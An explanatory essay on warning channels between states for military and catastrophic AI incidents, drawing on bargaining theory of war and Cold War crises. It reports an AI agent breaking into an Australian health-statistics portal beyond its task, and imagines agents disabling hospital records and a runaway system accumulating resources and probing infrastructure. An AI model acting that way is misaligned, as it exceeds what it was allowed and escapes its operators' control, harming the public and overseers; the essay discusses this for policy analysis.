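# Warning channels for military and catastrophic AI risks, and why openness between states matters

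## What a warning channel is, and which AI dangers it would carry

A risk-communication channel is an agreed route, with named people and procedures, for telling another party about a danger or an accident. The best-known example is the direct line between American and Soviet leaders, which the two countries agreed to set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly ordinary diplomatic messages travelled. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel matters most when one side knows that an event was an accident and the other is considering whether to respond to it as an attack.

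Suppose a company in one country runs an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision. One night the agent goes beyond its task and disables the patient records of a hospital network in a rival country. The hospitals turn ambulances away and cancel operations. By morning the rival's investigators have traced the intrusion to servers in the company's country. They cannot tell what instructions the agent had or whether an intelligence service gave them, and their ministers want to know within hours whether the country is under attack. The company's engineers may already have the answer in their logs, but the ministers cannot see those logs.

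A much milder version of this happened in 2026 between two allies. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed using emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't write to the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, 83 days after the event. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

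The harm was small. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said that the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote of "a new kind of cyber incident". Australia also had no reason to fear an American attack. If a hostile government had found the same intrusion in its own logs in June, it would have had nearly three months to decide for itself whether it was under attack.

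Misattribution means blaming the wrong actor for an event or mistaking an accident for a deliberate act. It can lead to escalation, where either side makes a dispute more violent or widens it. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University warn that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack, and that this ambiguity could itself destabilise a crisis.

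An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Some proposals use a narrower definition. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* counts only discrete events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually degrades, because an emergency line is unsuited to them. Under this definition, the hospital case would qualify, but the Medicare breach probably would not.

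### Kinds of channel

A hotline is a direct link between leaders or militaries for use in a crisis. Washington and Beijing have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008 (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). But according to Karson and Koh, arranging a call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, which would make it useless on the morning of the hospital case.

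Staff at routine notification centres exchange notifications, which are factual messages that something has happened or is about to happen, under an agreed rule or custom. The model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, through which the United States sends and receives messages about missile launches and arms control. Its director comes from the State Department and its deputy is a senior military officer, and Karson and Koh suggest copying this arrangement for AI. Because the staff of such a centre handle routine messages every week, they already know the forms and the people at the other end when an alarming message arrives.

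A technical contact point connects engineers or security analysts with their counterparts in the other country to compare logs, software flaws and network addresses. For AI, Karson and Koh propose that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers, support the State Department. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there.

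Unofficial dialogues are slower still and unsuited to emergencies. Track 2 dialogues bring together scholars, think-tank researchers and retired officers. Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials, who take part in a private capacity. Xiao and colleagues report that Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and security since October 2019. The talks have produced shared glossaries, among other things, which could help two duty officers working through interpreters agree on what "loss of control" means.

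No single kind of channel would be enough for the hospital case. A president can hold back a retaliation but must rely on analysts, who have no power over that decision, to judge whether a server log is genuine. The practical problem is connecting the two quickly, and it begins inside a government, well before any message is sent to another state.

### The four links

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, will often see a fault before any government does, because they hold the records of what their systems did. From there a warning may travel over four links:

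- **Developer to its own government.** If the company keeps quiet, its government can only reply, truthfully, that it knows of no such operation. The rival is likely to hear a denial.
- **Developer to military customer.** Armed forces that have bought a model may go on using it after the company has found a flaw, and their officers will be unable to explain its behaviour to anyone else.
- **Government to government.** Officials may have the facts and still not know which foreign office to call, or may reach one where nobody can assess what they are saying.
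- **Military to military.** Ship captains and air-defence crews react to what is on their screens. A message that stops at the foreign ministry may reach them after they have fired.

Not every warning needs all four. The hospital warning would go from the developer to its government and then to the rival government, while a warning about a faulty naval drone might go from the developer to its country's navy and then to the other country's navy. On any one route, though, one broken link is enough to leave the foreign receiver uninformed. Karson and Koh concede that incident reporting remains underdeveloped inside both the United States and China, and that a government's poor view of incidents at home could cause confusion abroad. They would still open the channel now, because building domestic reporting systems first may take too long.

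OpenAI sent its message directly to the Australian agency. This was workable between allies, though slow. Officials in a rival state would have less reason to trust an unsolicited email from a foreign company about a weakness in their own defences. The Australian case also shows a delay that the four links leave out, which is the time a warning takes to reach someone in the receiving government who can act on it.

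### Military dangers

The dangers fall into two groups: failures of AI used by armed forces, and failures or misuse of powerful AI that could cause a catastrophe without military involvement. How quickly a warning must arrive depends on how fast the harm unfolds. Any estimate of that time is rough, because governments have little experience of such incidents.

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human order, give the clearest case for a fast military line. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous system that malfunctions, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell the Chinese military that nobody intended what the system is doing. Such a message could prevent a wider clash even if it came too late to save the first target, but it would have to arrive within minutes, or at most before local commanders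 respond. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* points out that retaliating with AI-enabled platforms creates new opportunities for failure. Each side would then be least inclined to believe that a second malfunction was an accident.

An AI decision-support system assesses a situation or recommends actions to a commander, who makes the decision. Its errors are harder to see from outside. If the system wrongly reports that an enemy is massing troops, the enemy sees only the reinforcements the commander sends in response. The most useful warning is domestic, from the developer to the military customer, and it needs to arrive before anyone relies on the assessment, which may mean days or weeks ahead. Once forces have moved, telling the other side that the movement was based on an error and is being reversed could still help for some hours.

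The content of a warning depends on what went wrong. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) separates accidents, in which the AI malfunctions, from inadvertent escalation, in which leaders or operators intensify a situation by using the AI inappropriately. It adds unintentional conflict, in which uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave makes it hard for states to signal their intentions. "Our system malfunctioned" fairly describes an accident, but a commander who trusted a working system too much would need to send a different and more embarrassing message.

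When AI is used in early warning or nuclear command, there is almost no time to exchange warnings. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and some submarine-launched missiles take much less. If one state's software reports an attack that is not happening, the other state has only minutes to say that it has launched nothing, and an attacker would say the same. Advance warnings, such as notice of a planned missile test, are more useful because they remove a cause of alarm before states have only minutes to respond.

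A warning also needs to reach someone with the authority to stop. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on the principle that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control. Two years later US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a wider understanding between Xi and Donald Trump that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both principles still allow AI in the supporting systems. Xiao and colleagues consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and propose that the two states look for mutually acceptable red lines instead.

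### Catastrophic dangers

Loss of control means an AI system acting outside its operators' direction in a way they cannot promptly stop. In another of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that an advanced system from a laboratory in a third country has begun accumulating resources on stock markets and probing systems linked to critical infrastructure. China and the United States might have "only minutes" to work together. A warning could let banks freeze accounts and network operators cut connections. The warning would be far more useful if the laboratory sent it at the first odd behaviour, when there might still be days to act.

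A warning about an AI-driven cyberattack stays useful for longer, and its value fades gradually. Most urgently, a warning within hours can stop a government from blaming the wrong state. Technical details, such as the software flaw that the attack exploits, remain useful for days or weeks because operators of networks that the attack has not yet reached can fix the flaw. Even OpenAI's very late email, which would have been useless for preventing misattribution, gave the Australian agency a real vulnerability to confirm and repair.

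When an AI model helps someone pursue biological weapons, there is usually more time to respond at the start. Xiao and colleagues note the concern that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that once belonged to advanced state laboratories. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model must still obtain materials and do the laboratory work, so a warning that arrives within days may let police intervene. After a release, health authorities need to hear at once, because a contagious disease spreads further with each day's delay. In these cases the channel mostly helps states contain a shared threat, though misreading the other side's intentions is still a smaller part of the problem.

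A warning can do least to reverse the theft of model weights, the files that hold a trained model, because copies are easy to make and impossible to recall. If the warning arrives within the first hours, foreign police or hosting companies might seize a server before the files spread. For weeks after that, a warning can still help other countries prepare for what the thief could do with the model. All this assumes that both governments want to stop the thief. If one suspects the other of the theft, a cooperative channel is of little use, and Karson and Koh would use other mechanisms for clearly adversarial incidents that governments attribute to a state.

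### Crisis communication and peacetime transparency

So far this section has covered crisis communication, which means sending messages about a particular event while there is still time to affect the response. Transparency is broader and means making information about one's capabilities, intentions or accidents available to others. In peacetime, a state might disclose how its military tests autonomous weapons or which decisions it reserves for humans. Both are confidence-building measures, steps short of arms control that make a state's military conduct easier for others to understand. Shoker and colleagues place communication and transparency in separate categories but acknowledge that many measures fit more than one.

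A crisis message is hard to interpret without earlier openness. An admiral who is told that "an autonomous vessel has lost its link and will return to base", but has never heard of the vessel, cannot know whether it normally returns to base after losing its link. If the two navies had discussed such failures in advance, the admiral could compare the message with the vessel's track on radar. Information shared in peacetime also goes out of date, and an admiral can learn from a testing document how a system should behave, but not why one is heading for the coast tonight.

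Secrecy limits how much states will share beforehand. Shoker and colleagues observe that states often resist agreements that require too much transparency about their capabilities. They suggest that because safety research is partly separate from performance research, states could share safety research while withholding much of their performance research. The two are harder to separate in military systems, where an enemy can exploit a known failure.

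Recent plans combine routine exchanges with urgent alerts. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They would adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. Before the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the planned US-China dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents. The testing discussions would give officials a reason to talk when nothing is wrong, and a record of ordinary exchanges to compare with the first urgent one.

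## How missing information turns an accident into a conflict

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. Two governments that could roughly foresee how a war would end should therefore be able to agree on something close to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war. He explains it by what each side knows but cannot convincingly tell the other, and governments face the same difficulty after an accident.

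### The bargain that both sides miss

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and B wins all of it with probability 0.4. A's losses from the war would be equivalent to 0.1 of the territory, and B's to 0.15. A can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. Both would do better with any settlement that gives A more than 0.5 of the territory and leaves B more than 0.25, so any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 is better than war for both.

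Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are each side's costs of war, so its width is the sum of the two costs. It exists whenever war is costly, provided that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide what they are quarrelling over. Fearon thinks the second condition is usually easy to meet, because states can add payments or concessions on other issues.

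Now suppose B wrongly believes A's chance of winning is only 0.3, perhaps because A has a weapon B doesn't know about. B expects 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 from a war, so it will offer A at most 0.45. A knows fighting is worth 0.5 to it and refuses. They go to war even though many divisions would have left both better off.

Fearon argues that B's ignorance does not fully explain this war. B should realise that A may know something, and both would gain by comparing what they know, so something must stop them from doing so. B has reason to discount what A says, because a weak state would also claim to have a secret weapon if the claim earned it a better offer. A could prove the claim by showing the weapon, but B could then prepare against it. Fearon finds both obstacles before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japanese leaders knew how good their army had become, but the Russians had no reason to believe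 them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

The hidden fact can also be how much a state is willing to suffer. Suppose A still wins with probability 0.6 but doesn't know whether B's losses from war would be 0.15 or only 0.05, with a 70% chance of the higher figure. A can safely demand 0.65, which B would accept in either case. If A demands 0.75 instead, B accepts if its losses would be high and fights if they would be low. Since A's expected payoff from war is 0.5, the larger demand is worth 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675 to A, slightly more than 0.65. A government that maximizes its expected payoff therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a 30% chance of war. Asking B would not solve the problem, because B has an incentive to say its losses would be low even when they would be high.

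After an accident, the missing information is what someone intended. In the hospital case, the government whose company ran the agent has good reason to tell the truth, since it gains nothing from a war it did not plan. But a government that had ordered the intrusion would also want to say it was an accident.

### The security dilemma and the spiral model

States can frighten each other even when they have no particular dispute. Many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma (Jervis 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but before the First World War, Britain could not build a navy big enough to guard its shipping without also being able to raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

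Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to show how states that all want peace can still lose it. A group of hunters will eat well if they all stay at their posts and trap a stag, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, yet a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will chase the rabbit, and voicing that doubt makes the others more likely to leave too.

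How long a state can wait for an explanation depends heavily on how much harm it would suffer by trusting the wrong neighbour. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does before deciding, but a more fragile state has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Likewise, ministers have more time to listen to an explanation if their hospitals can restore records from backups within a day.

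The spiral model describes how the fear grows. One government buys weapons for its own defence. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the motive, so it arms too. Jervis attributes what happens next to two linked failures of empathy. The first government does not see that its weapons look threatening, so it assumes the neighbour knows it is harmless. It then concludes that only an aggressor would have armed in response. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

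An accident could start a spiral of this kind. Officials in the country whose agent disabled the hospitals know that they did not order this. If they assume that everyone else knows it too, they will take the rival's military alert for a pretext. The victim therefore needs to hear that the event was an accident, and the other government needs to hear that the victim's alert is a precaution. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about nuclear accidents in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). He thought that a rival would react with less alarm if it did not have to guess what had happened or how the other side was interpreting it.

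Reassurance is sometimes the wrong policy. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s, wanting to avoid a needless conflict, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and that their policy "helped destroy Europe". Deterrence theorists worry more about this danger than spiral theorists do. *What is Escalation?* (2024) reviews both traditions and reports that scholars still disagree fundamentally about which words and actions escalate a dispute and which calm it.

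Jervis's remedy is to let each side inspect the other. Inspection relieves immediate worries and gives some warning of later dangers, though it can't guarantee that a neighbour will stay peaceful. Breaking one large act of trust into many small ones also helps, because each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking much. Routine notices about minor AI faults could serve as these small acts, since a false notice would do limited harm and the receiver could often discover that it was false.

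### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in self-defence. Schelling analysed this situation in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition).

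Schelling built a simple game to test whether each layer of suspicion adds to the danger when both sides are rational. In this game, fear of an attack either changes neither side's decision or makes war certain, rather than building up gradually. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, being the victim of one is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20% on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4. Both hold back, and since each can see that the other will, neither has reason to worry that the other will attack out of fear. If one side's chance of an irrational attack rises above 50%, the other does better by striking first, and both attack.

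The gradual build-up returns once each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A radar crew may mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or the reverse. With given equipment, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. When A becomes more afraid of an attack, it tells its crews to demand less evidence before launching, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. B sees the increased danger and lowers its own standard of evidence, and A then lowers its standard further. Each government acts sensibly at each step, but both end up less safe than if they had agreed to wait longer. Schelling doubted that they could enforce such an agreement, because neither can observe how long the other's commanders will wait to be sure.

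Fearon is sceptical of this reasoning. He finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to resolve the problem by communicating if both prefer peace and only need to know that the other does too. He cites Robert Powell's argument that no such dynamic arises between rational adversaries. Fearon's objection is persuasive for the first game, where Schelling himself found no spiral, but less so for the radar crews, who may have to decide before any message arrives. It also assumes that the two sides can reach each other and be believed.

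He does accept that an advantage in striking first makes other causes of war more dangerous. In the territorial example, suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does. A will now keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.6 of the territory, and B only if A gets no more than 0.65. The bargaining range is now a fifth as wide as before, so a fairly small misjudgement is enough to close it.

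Schelling also observed that an accident leads to war only if somebody decides to respond. If one side's forces can survive an attack, the other side can be calmer too, because it knows its rival has no need to rush.

### Accident or attack: an example with numbers

The hospital case shows how much a message can change a decision. The figures here are invented. Before hearing anything from abroad, the ministers think there is a 20% chance that the intrusion was deliberate, based on what they know of the rival government and how often software goes wrong.

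The ministers also need a rule for when to retaliate. Schelling derived one for deciding whether to strike first, and it applies here too. Under this rule, a country acts when the odds of an attack exceed the harm of striking wrongly divided by the harm of wrongly holding back. If the ministers think ignoring a real attack would be twice as bad as punishing an innocent country, the threshold is odds of 1 to 2, so they will retaliate if the chance of an attack is above one third.

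Then the ministers receive a message through the channel that it was an accident. Suppose governments send this message after 90% of accidents, and attackers send it falsely after 60% of attacks. The ministers can apply Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. They multiply the old odds of an attack, 1 to 4, by the ratio of the two rates, 60 to 90. The new odds are 1 to 6, a chance of about 14%.

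If no message comes, the ministers should become much more worried. Attackers stay silent 40% of the time and innocent governments only 10% of the time, so silence multiplies the odds of an attack by four. This raises the chance of an attack to 50%, and the ministers retaliate.

Now suppose the message comes with evidence that the ministers can check. An innocent government can supply it after 90% of accidents, but an attacker could fake it only 5% of the time. The odds that it was an attack fall to 1 to 72, or about 1.4%.

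In a crisis the ministers might start at 50%. The same messages then lead to quite different results:

| What the ministers receive | Chance of attack, starting from 20% | Chance of attack, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| "It was an accident" | about 14% | 40% |
| Silence, where they expected a message | 50% | 80% |
| Evidence they can check | about 1.4% | about 5% |

In calm times the ministers are already below the one-third threshold for retaliating, so the bare statement doesn't change their decision. In the crisis it lowers their estimate only from 50% to 40%, and they still retaliate. Evidence lowers it to about 5%, so they do not retaliate. Governments therefore need checkable evidence most when relations are worst, which is also when they will be least willing to start arranging how to provide it.

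Silence is informative only where governments customarily send notices. Suppose there were no such custom, and governments sent a message after 10% of accidents and 7% of attacks. Hearing nothing would raise the ministers' estimate of the chance of an attack from 20% to only 20.5%. Any government today that hears nothing from abroad about an AI fault is in roughly the same position.

A custom of sending notices can also be dangerous if the channel is unreliable, because ministers come to treat silence as a sign of attack. Without a channel, ministers who start with a 20% estimate that they were attacked do not retaliate. With one, they retaliate whenever no notice arrives, which happens after one accident in ten. Some of the innocent governments that suffer this retaliation will have been slow to send a notice, or will not yet have heard from the company concerned. On these figures the ministers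 still gain overall, because the lack of a notice also helps them identify 40% of real attacks. A short first notice, saying only that something has gone wrong and that details will follow, would reduce the risk to innocent governments.

The balance is much clearer in the crisis, where the ministers would retaliate after every accident if they had no evidence, but after only one in ten if they had it.

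### Cheap talk and costly signals

The 60% is the weakest figure in the example. If attackers learn that the ministers stand down whenever they hear the word "accident", more attackers will use it. Once attackers send the message as often as innocent governments do, the ratio is 1 and the ministers' estimate returns to 20%, even if the sender is sincere.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Fearon lets B announce which interests it would fight for before A makes its demand. If the announcement does not affect either side's payoffs, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. He sets aside cases in which A chooses at random. As with the attackers, every kind of B would make whichever announcement produced the mildest demand. This gave German leaders a reason to dismiss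 Russia's verbal warnings as bluster in July 1914.

A state's claim that an attack was an accident is sometimes credible. Some attackers would not make that claim falsely, because they want the victim to know who attacked and give way. Others will need the victim to believe them later, and Fearon accepts that a reputation built over repeated dealings can make announcements credible. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) presents a model in which cheap talk is normally uninformative, but even a tiny cost can make messages partly informative if it affects senders differently. It also cites Baliga and Sjöström's work on arms races, which found that talk alone can greatly improve the outcome when states determined to arm regardless are very rare. This suggests that talk helps most between governments that already have little reason to suspect each other.

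A costly signal is an act that would be too burdensome for a sender that was bluffing. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if broken. A state can use any of these to show that it will fight, but some are dangerous. For example, a government that mobilises troops to prove its resolve also moves closer to a war it may want to avoid.

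After an accident, a government needs to prove that it is not attacking. The best signal is one that would ruin an attack but do little harm to an innocent government. Bringing aircraft home is a good example, because an attacker would lose its chance to strike. Switching off an AI agent while the victim watches the intrusion stop is a weaker signal, because an attacker may already have done the damage it wanted.

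In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked how the United States would prove to the Soviet Union that it was not launching a surprise attack. He thought that telling the truth would seldom be enough, and that the government would have to show where its forces were and that they could not exploit Soviet restraint.

Schelling distinguished two tasks for an inspection system. One is to catch a state that is hiding something. Inspectors gain confidence slowly, by searching and finding nothing, and can widen the search if they have doubts. The other is to let an innocent state demonstrate its innocence, which in a crisis requires positive evidence of what its forces are doing. Radar that a determined attacker could evade might still be good enough for a pilot who flies past it on purpose to be seen. So even a fairly modest system can help a state that is trying to convince others of its innocence.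 But the system has to exist beforehand, because in the cases Schelling had in mind there would be hours to negotiate at best.

### What the models leave out

Fearon treats each state as a single actor with one set of beliefs. He explicitly sets aside leaders who benefit from a war while their citizens suffer from it. He also leaves out disagreements within a government, which matter a good deal for warnings. A foreign ministry may want to report an accident while the armed forces want to conceal the system involved. The state receiving the warning may then get two different accounts and interpret the difference as deceit.

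Schelling wrote that even an orderly government is "an imperfect decision system". Its hurried decisions may depend on who is in the room or which study happens to be finished, and officers with delegated authority may not choose what their president would have chosen. If a government truthfully reports that it has ordered no attack, and a local commander then orders one on their own, the receiver will not easily believe the next message.

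The Bayesian example also assumes that the ministers weigh evidence correctly and that there are only two explanations. People tend to attribute others' actions to character and overlook circumstances, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found a similar bias in language models playing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. There may also be a third explanation that is the right one. Schelling worried that outsiders might stage an incident to set two powers against each other, and a criminal group that hijacked a company's agent could do the same. Neither "accident" nor "attack" would then describe what the company's government knows.

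Some leaders gain from leaving a rival uncertain. Schelling described brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not fully control, to make the other side give way. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models such a contest between two parties. Each has a private estimate of what winning would be worth to it and decides how far to go before conceding, while the risk of a disaster neither wants keeps growing. A leader relying on that risk may have little reason to explain quickly that a frightening incident was only a software fault.

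Other conflicts would remain even if both sides knew everything. Fearon shows that a declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state cannot commit to acting moderately once it is stronger. A government convinced that a rival's lead in AI would soon become decisive could be in this position, and incident reports would not remove its reason to attack.

Finally, some leaders simply want a war. Fearon allows that Hitler may have been one of the rare leaders who liked the gamble itself. Such a leader may welcome an accident as a pretext. An explanation of the accident will not change his mind, but it may still reach people whose support he needs. Germany's chancellor in 1914 took care not to look like the aggressor, because he feared losing the Social Democrats at home and public opinion in Britain.

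## Crises in which a message was late, lost, misread or never sent

In theory, two governments can fight because one lacks a fact that the other could have supplied. The clearest modern case of a failed message leading to an attack is the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, where misread intercepts led to American air strikes within a day. Most of the other well-known cases caused only alarm, and historians still disagree about how serious some of them were.

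### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade. For several days, he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained by letter while their forces encountered each other at sea and in the air.

On 26 October Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, proposed that to end the crisis, Soviet ships would carry no more arms to Cuba and the United States would promise not to invade the island. A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington), and it reached the White House at 9:15 that evening, Washington time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* attributes the delay of more than eleven hours to translating the letter, cabling it to the State Department and delivering it. The embassy dated its cable 7 p.m.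 Moscow time, or noon in Washington, which suggests that most of the delay came after the translators had finished.

By the next morning Khrushchev had publicly added the condition that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. We can only guess whether a quicker American answer would have settled the matter on his first terms. On 28 October both leaders stopped waiting for the cables. Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the Soviet missiles read out on the radio, and Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, answered before the official text reached him. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line the following year.

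Besides the delays, Khrushchev could not be sure that Kennedy would believe him. He assured Kennedy that the ships then sailing for Cuba carried no weapons, and added, "I don't know whether you can understand me and believe me." On the day the letter arrived, Alexander Fomin, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, put a similar offer to an American television journalist over lunch. This seemed to confirm the letter, and Kennedy's advisers thought the two approaches were coordinated, but Fomin had been acting on his own initiative.

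At about noon Washington time on 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Captain Charles Maultsby was flying to the North Pole and back to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests, and the northern lights kept him from navigating properly by the stars. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear warheads took off to bring him home. The National Security Archive (2008), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, reconstructs the flight from maps and memos that the reporter Michael Dobbs found.

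The American military was slow to warn its civilian leaders. Air Force staff could follow Maultsby by listening to Soviet air-defence radio, but nobody told the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, until 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after the plane had crossed the border. McNamara told Kennedy four minutes later. Until they were told, neither man could have explained the flight to Moscow. Secrecy also made it harder to help the pilot. The navigators could not tell him what the eavesdroppers knew, so they had him turn until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip.

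Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided to a landing in Alaska. The next day Khrushchev complained that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". Kennedy replied that it had been a navigational error and that he regretted it. The route and times are well documented, but some of the more dramatic stories are less reliable. An Air Force general later recalled McNamara shouting that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the hotline did not yet exist. No published Soviet record shows how close anyone came to treating the plane as a bomber.

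### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines were also on their way to Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy knew about the submarines but not the torpedoes. It planned to make the submarines surface by dropping practice depth charges, which were about the size of hand grenades. On 24 October the State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry and other governments. A submarine that heard four or five harmless explosions was to come up on an easterly course.

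The notice seems to have reached the ministry but not the submarines. In interviews decades later, the submarine commanders said they had never received it (National Security Archive, 2012). But according to a chronology on the Archive's website, which follows a book by the American naval veteran Peter Huchthausen, headquarters passed the procedure to the submarines on 25 October, and the crew of B-59 still thought they were under attack. Radio contact was poor, so both accounts could be partly right. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, lists unreliable communications among the pressures that might have led commanders to consider using a nuclear weapon.

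On 27 October American destroyers dropped charges and grenades around B-59, and that evening its failing batteries forced it to surface. Accounts differ on what its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did. Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio-intercept team on board, said that Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was still underwater and ordered the crew to make the nuclear torpedo ready. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said that after B-59 surfaced, Savitsky came up into searchlights and gunfire, decided that war had begun, and called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo. In Ketov's account, a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo officer.

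The evidence for this account is thin. Ketov was not on board, and Orlov did not see what happened on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but he avoided the question of nuclear weapons in his only known public talk on the subject, translated by the National Security Archive (2022). He said only that a captain who dived on instinct at that moment would have believed himself at war. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reported that the other commanders did not believe Savitsky had given such an order, though Ketov's later interview supports the story. They also cited Orlov's view that the greater danger was an accident among exhausted men with failing equipment.

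Even a captain who had read the American notice might have been frightened, because it described only a few harmless explosions. According to Arkhipov, planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired more than 300 shells, while destroyers cut across the submarine's path. An American officer who took part in the hunt later acknowledged that the signalling charges might have sounded very different to the sailors below.

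### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) makes clear that nobody seriously disputes this. Washington's response was restrained. American listening posts had picked up contradictory orders to the boats, and McNamara thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. President Lyndon Johnson sent Hanoi a protest note and kept the patrol going with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*.

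Two nights later the crews of both ships believed that they were under attack again. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds at radar contacts, and the ships swerved to avoid about two dozen reported torpedoes. Robert Hanyok later examined the incident in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, an internal history from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. He concluded that there were no torpedoes or boats, and found that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging two of the boats damaged on 2 August.

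The mistake began when an American listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted part of an order telling three boats to prepare for *hanh quan*. The analysts took this to mean military operations, but it can also mean a long march or movement, which for boats would be a voyage. Although the message mentioned no target, Phu Bai sent its most urgent class of alert, warning of a possible attack on the destroyers. Navy analysts in the Philippines thought the same message was about fuel for a damaged boat, but they gave their report a lower priority, and it went out about two hours after the shooting had stopped. At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai itself reported that the damaged boats were getting ready for a tow, but nobody withdrew the alert.

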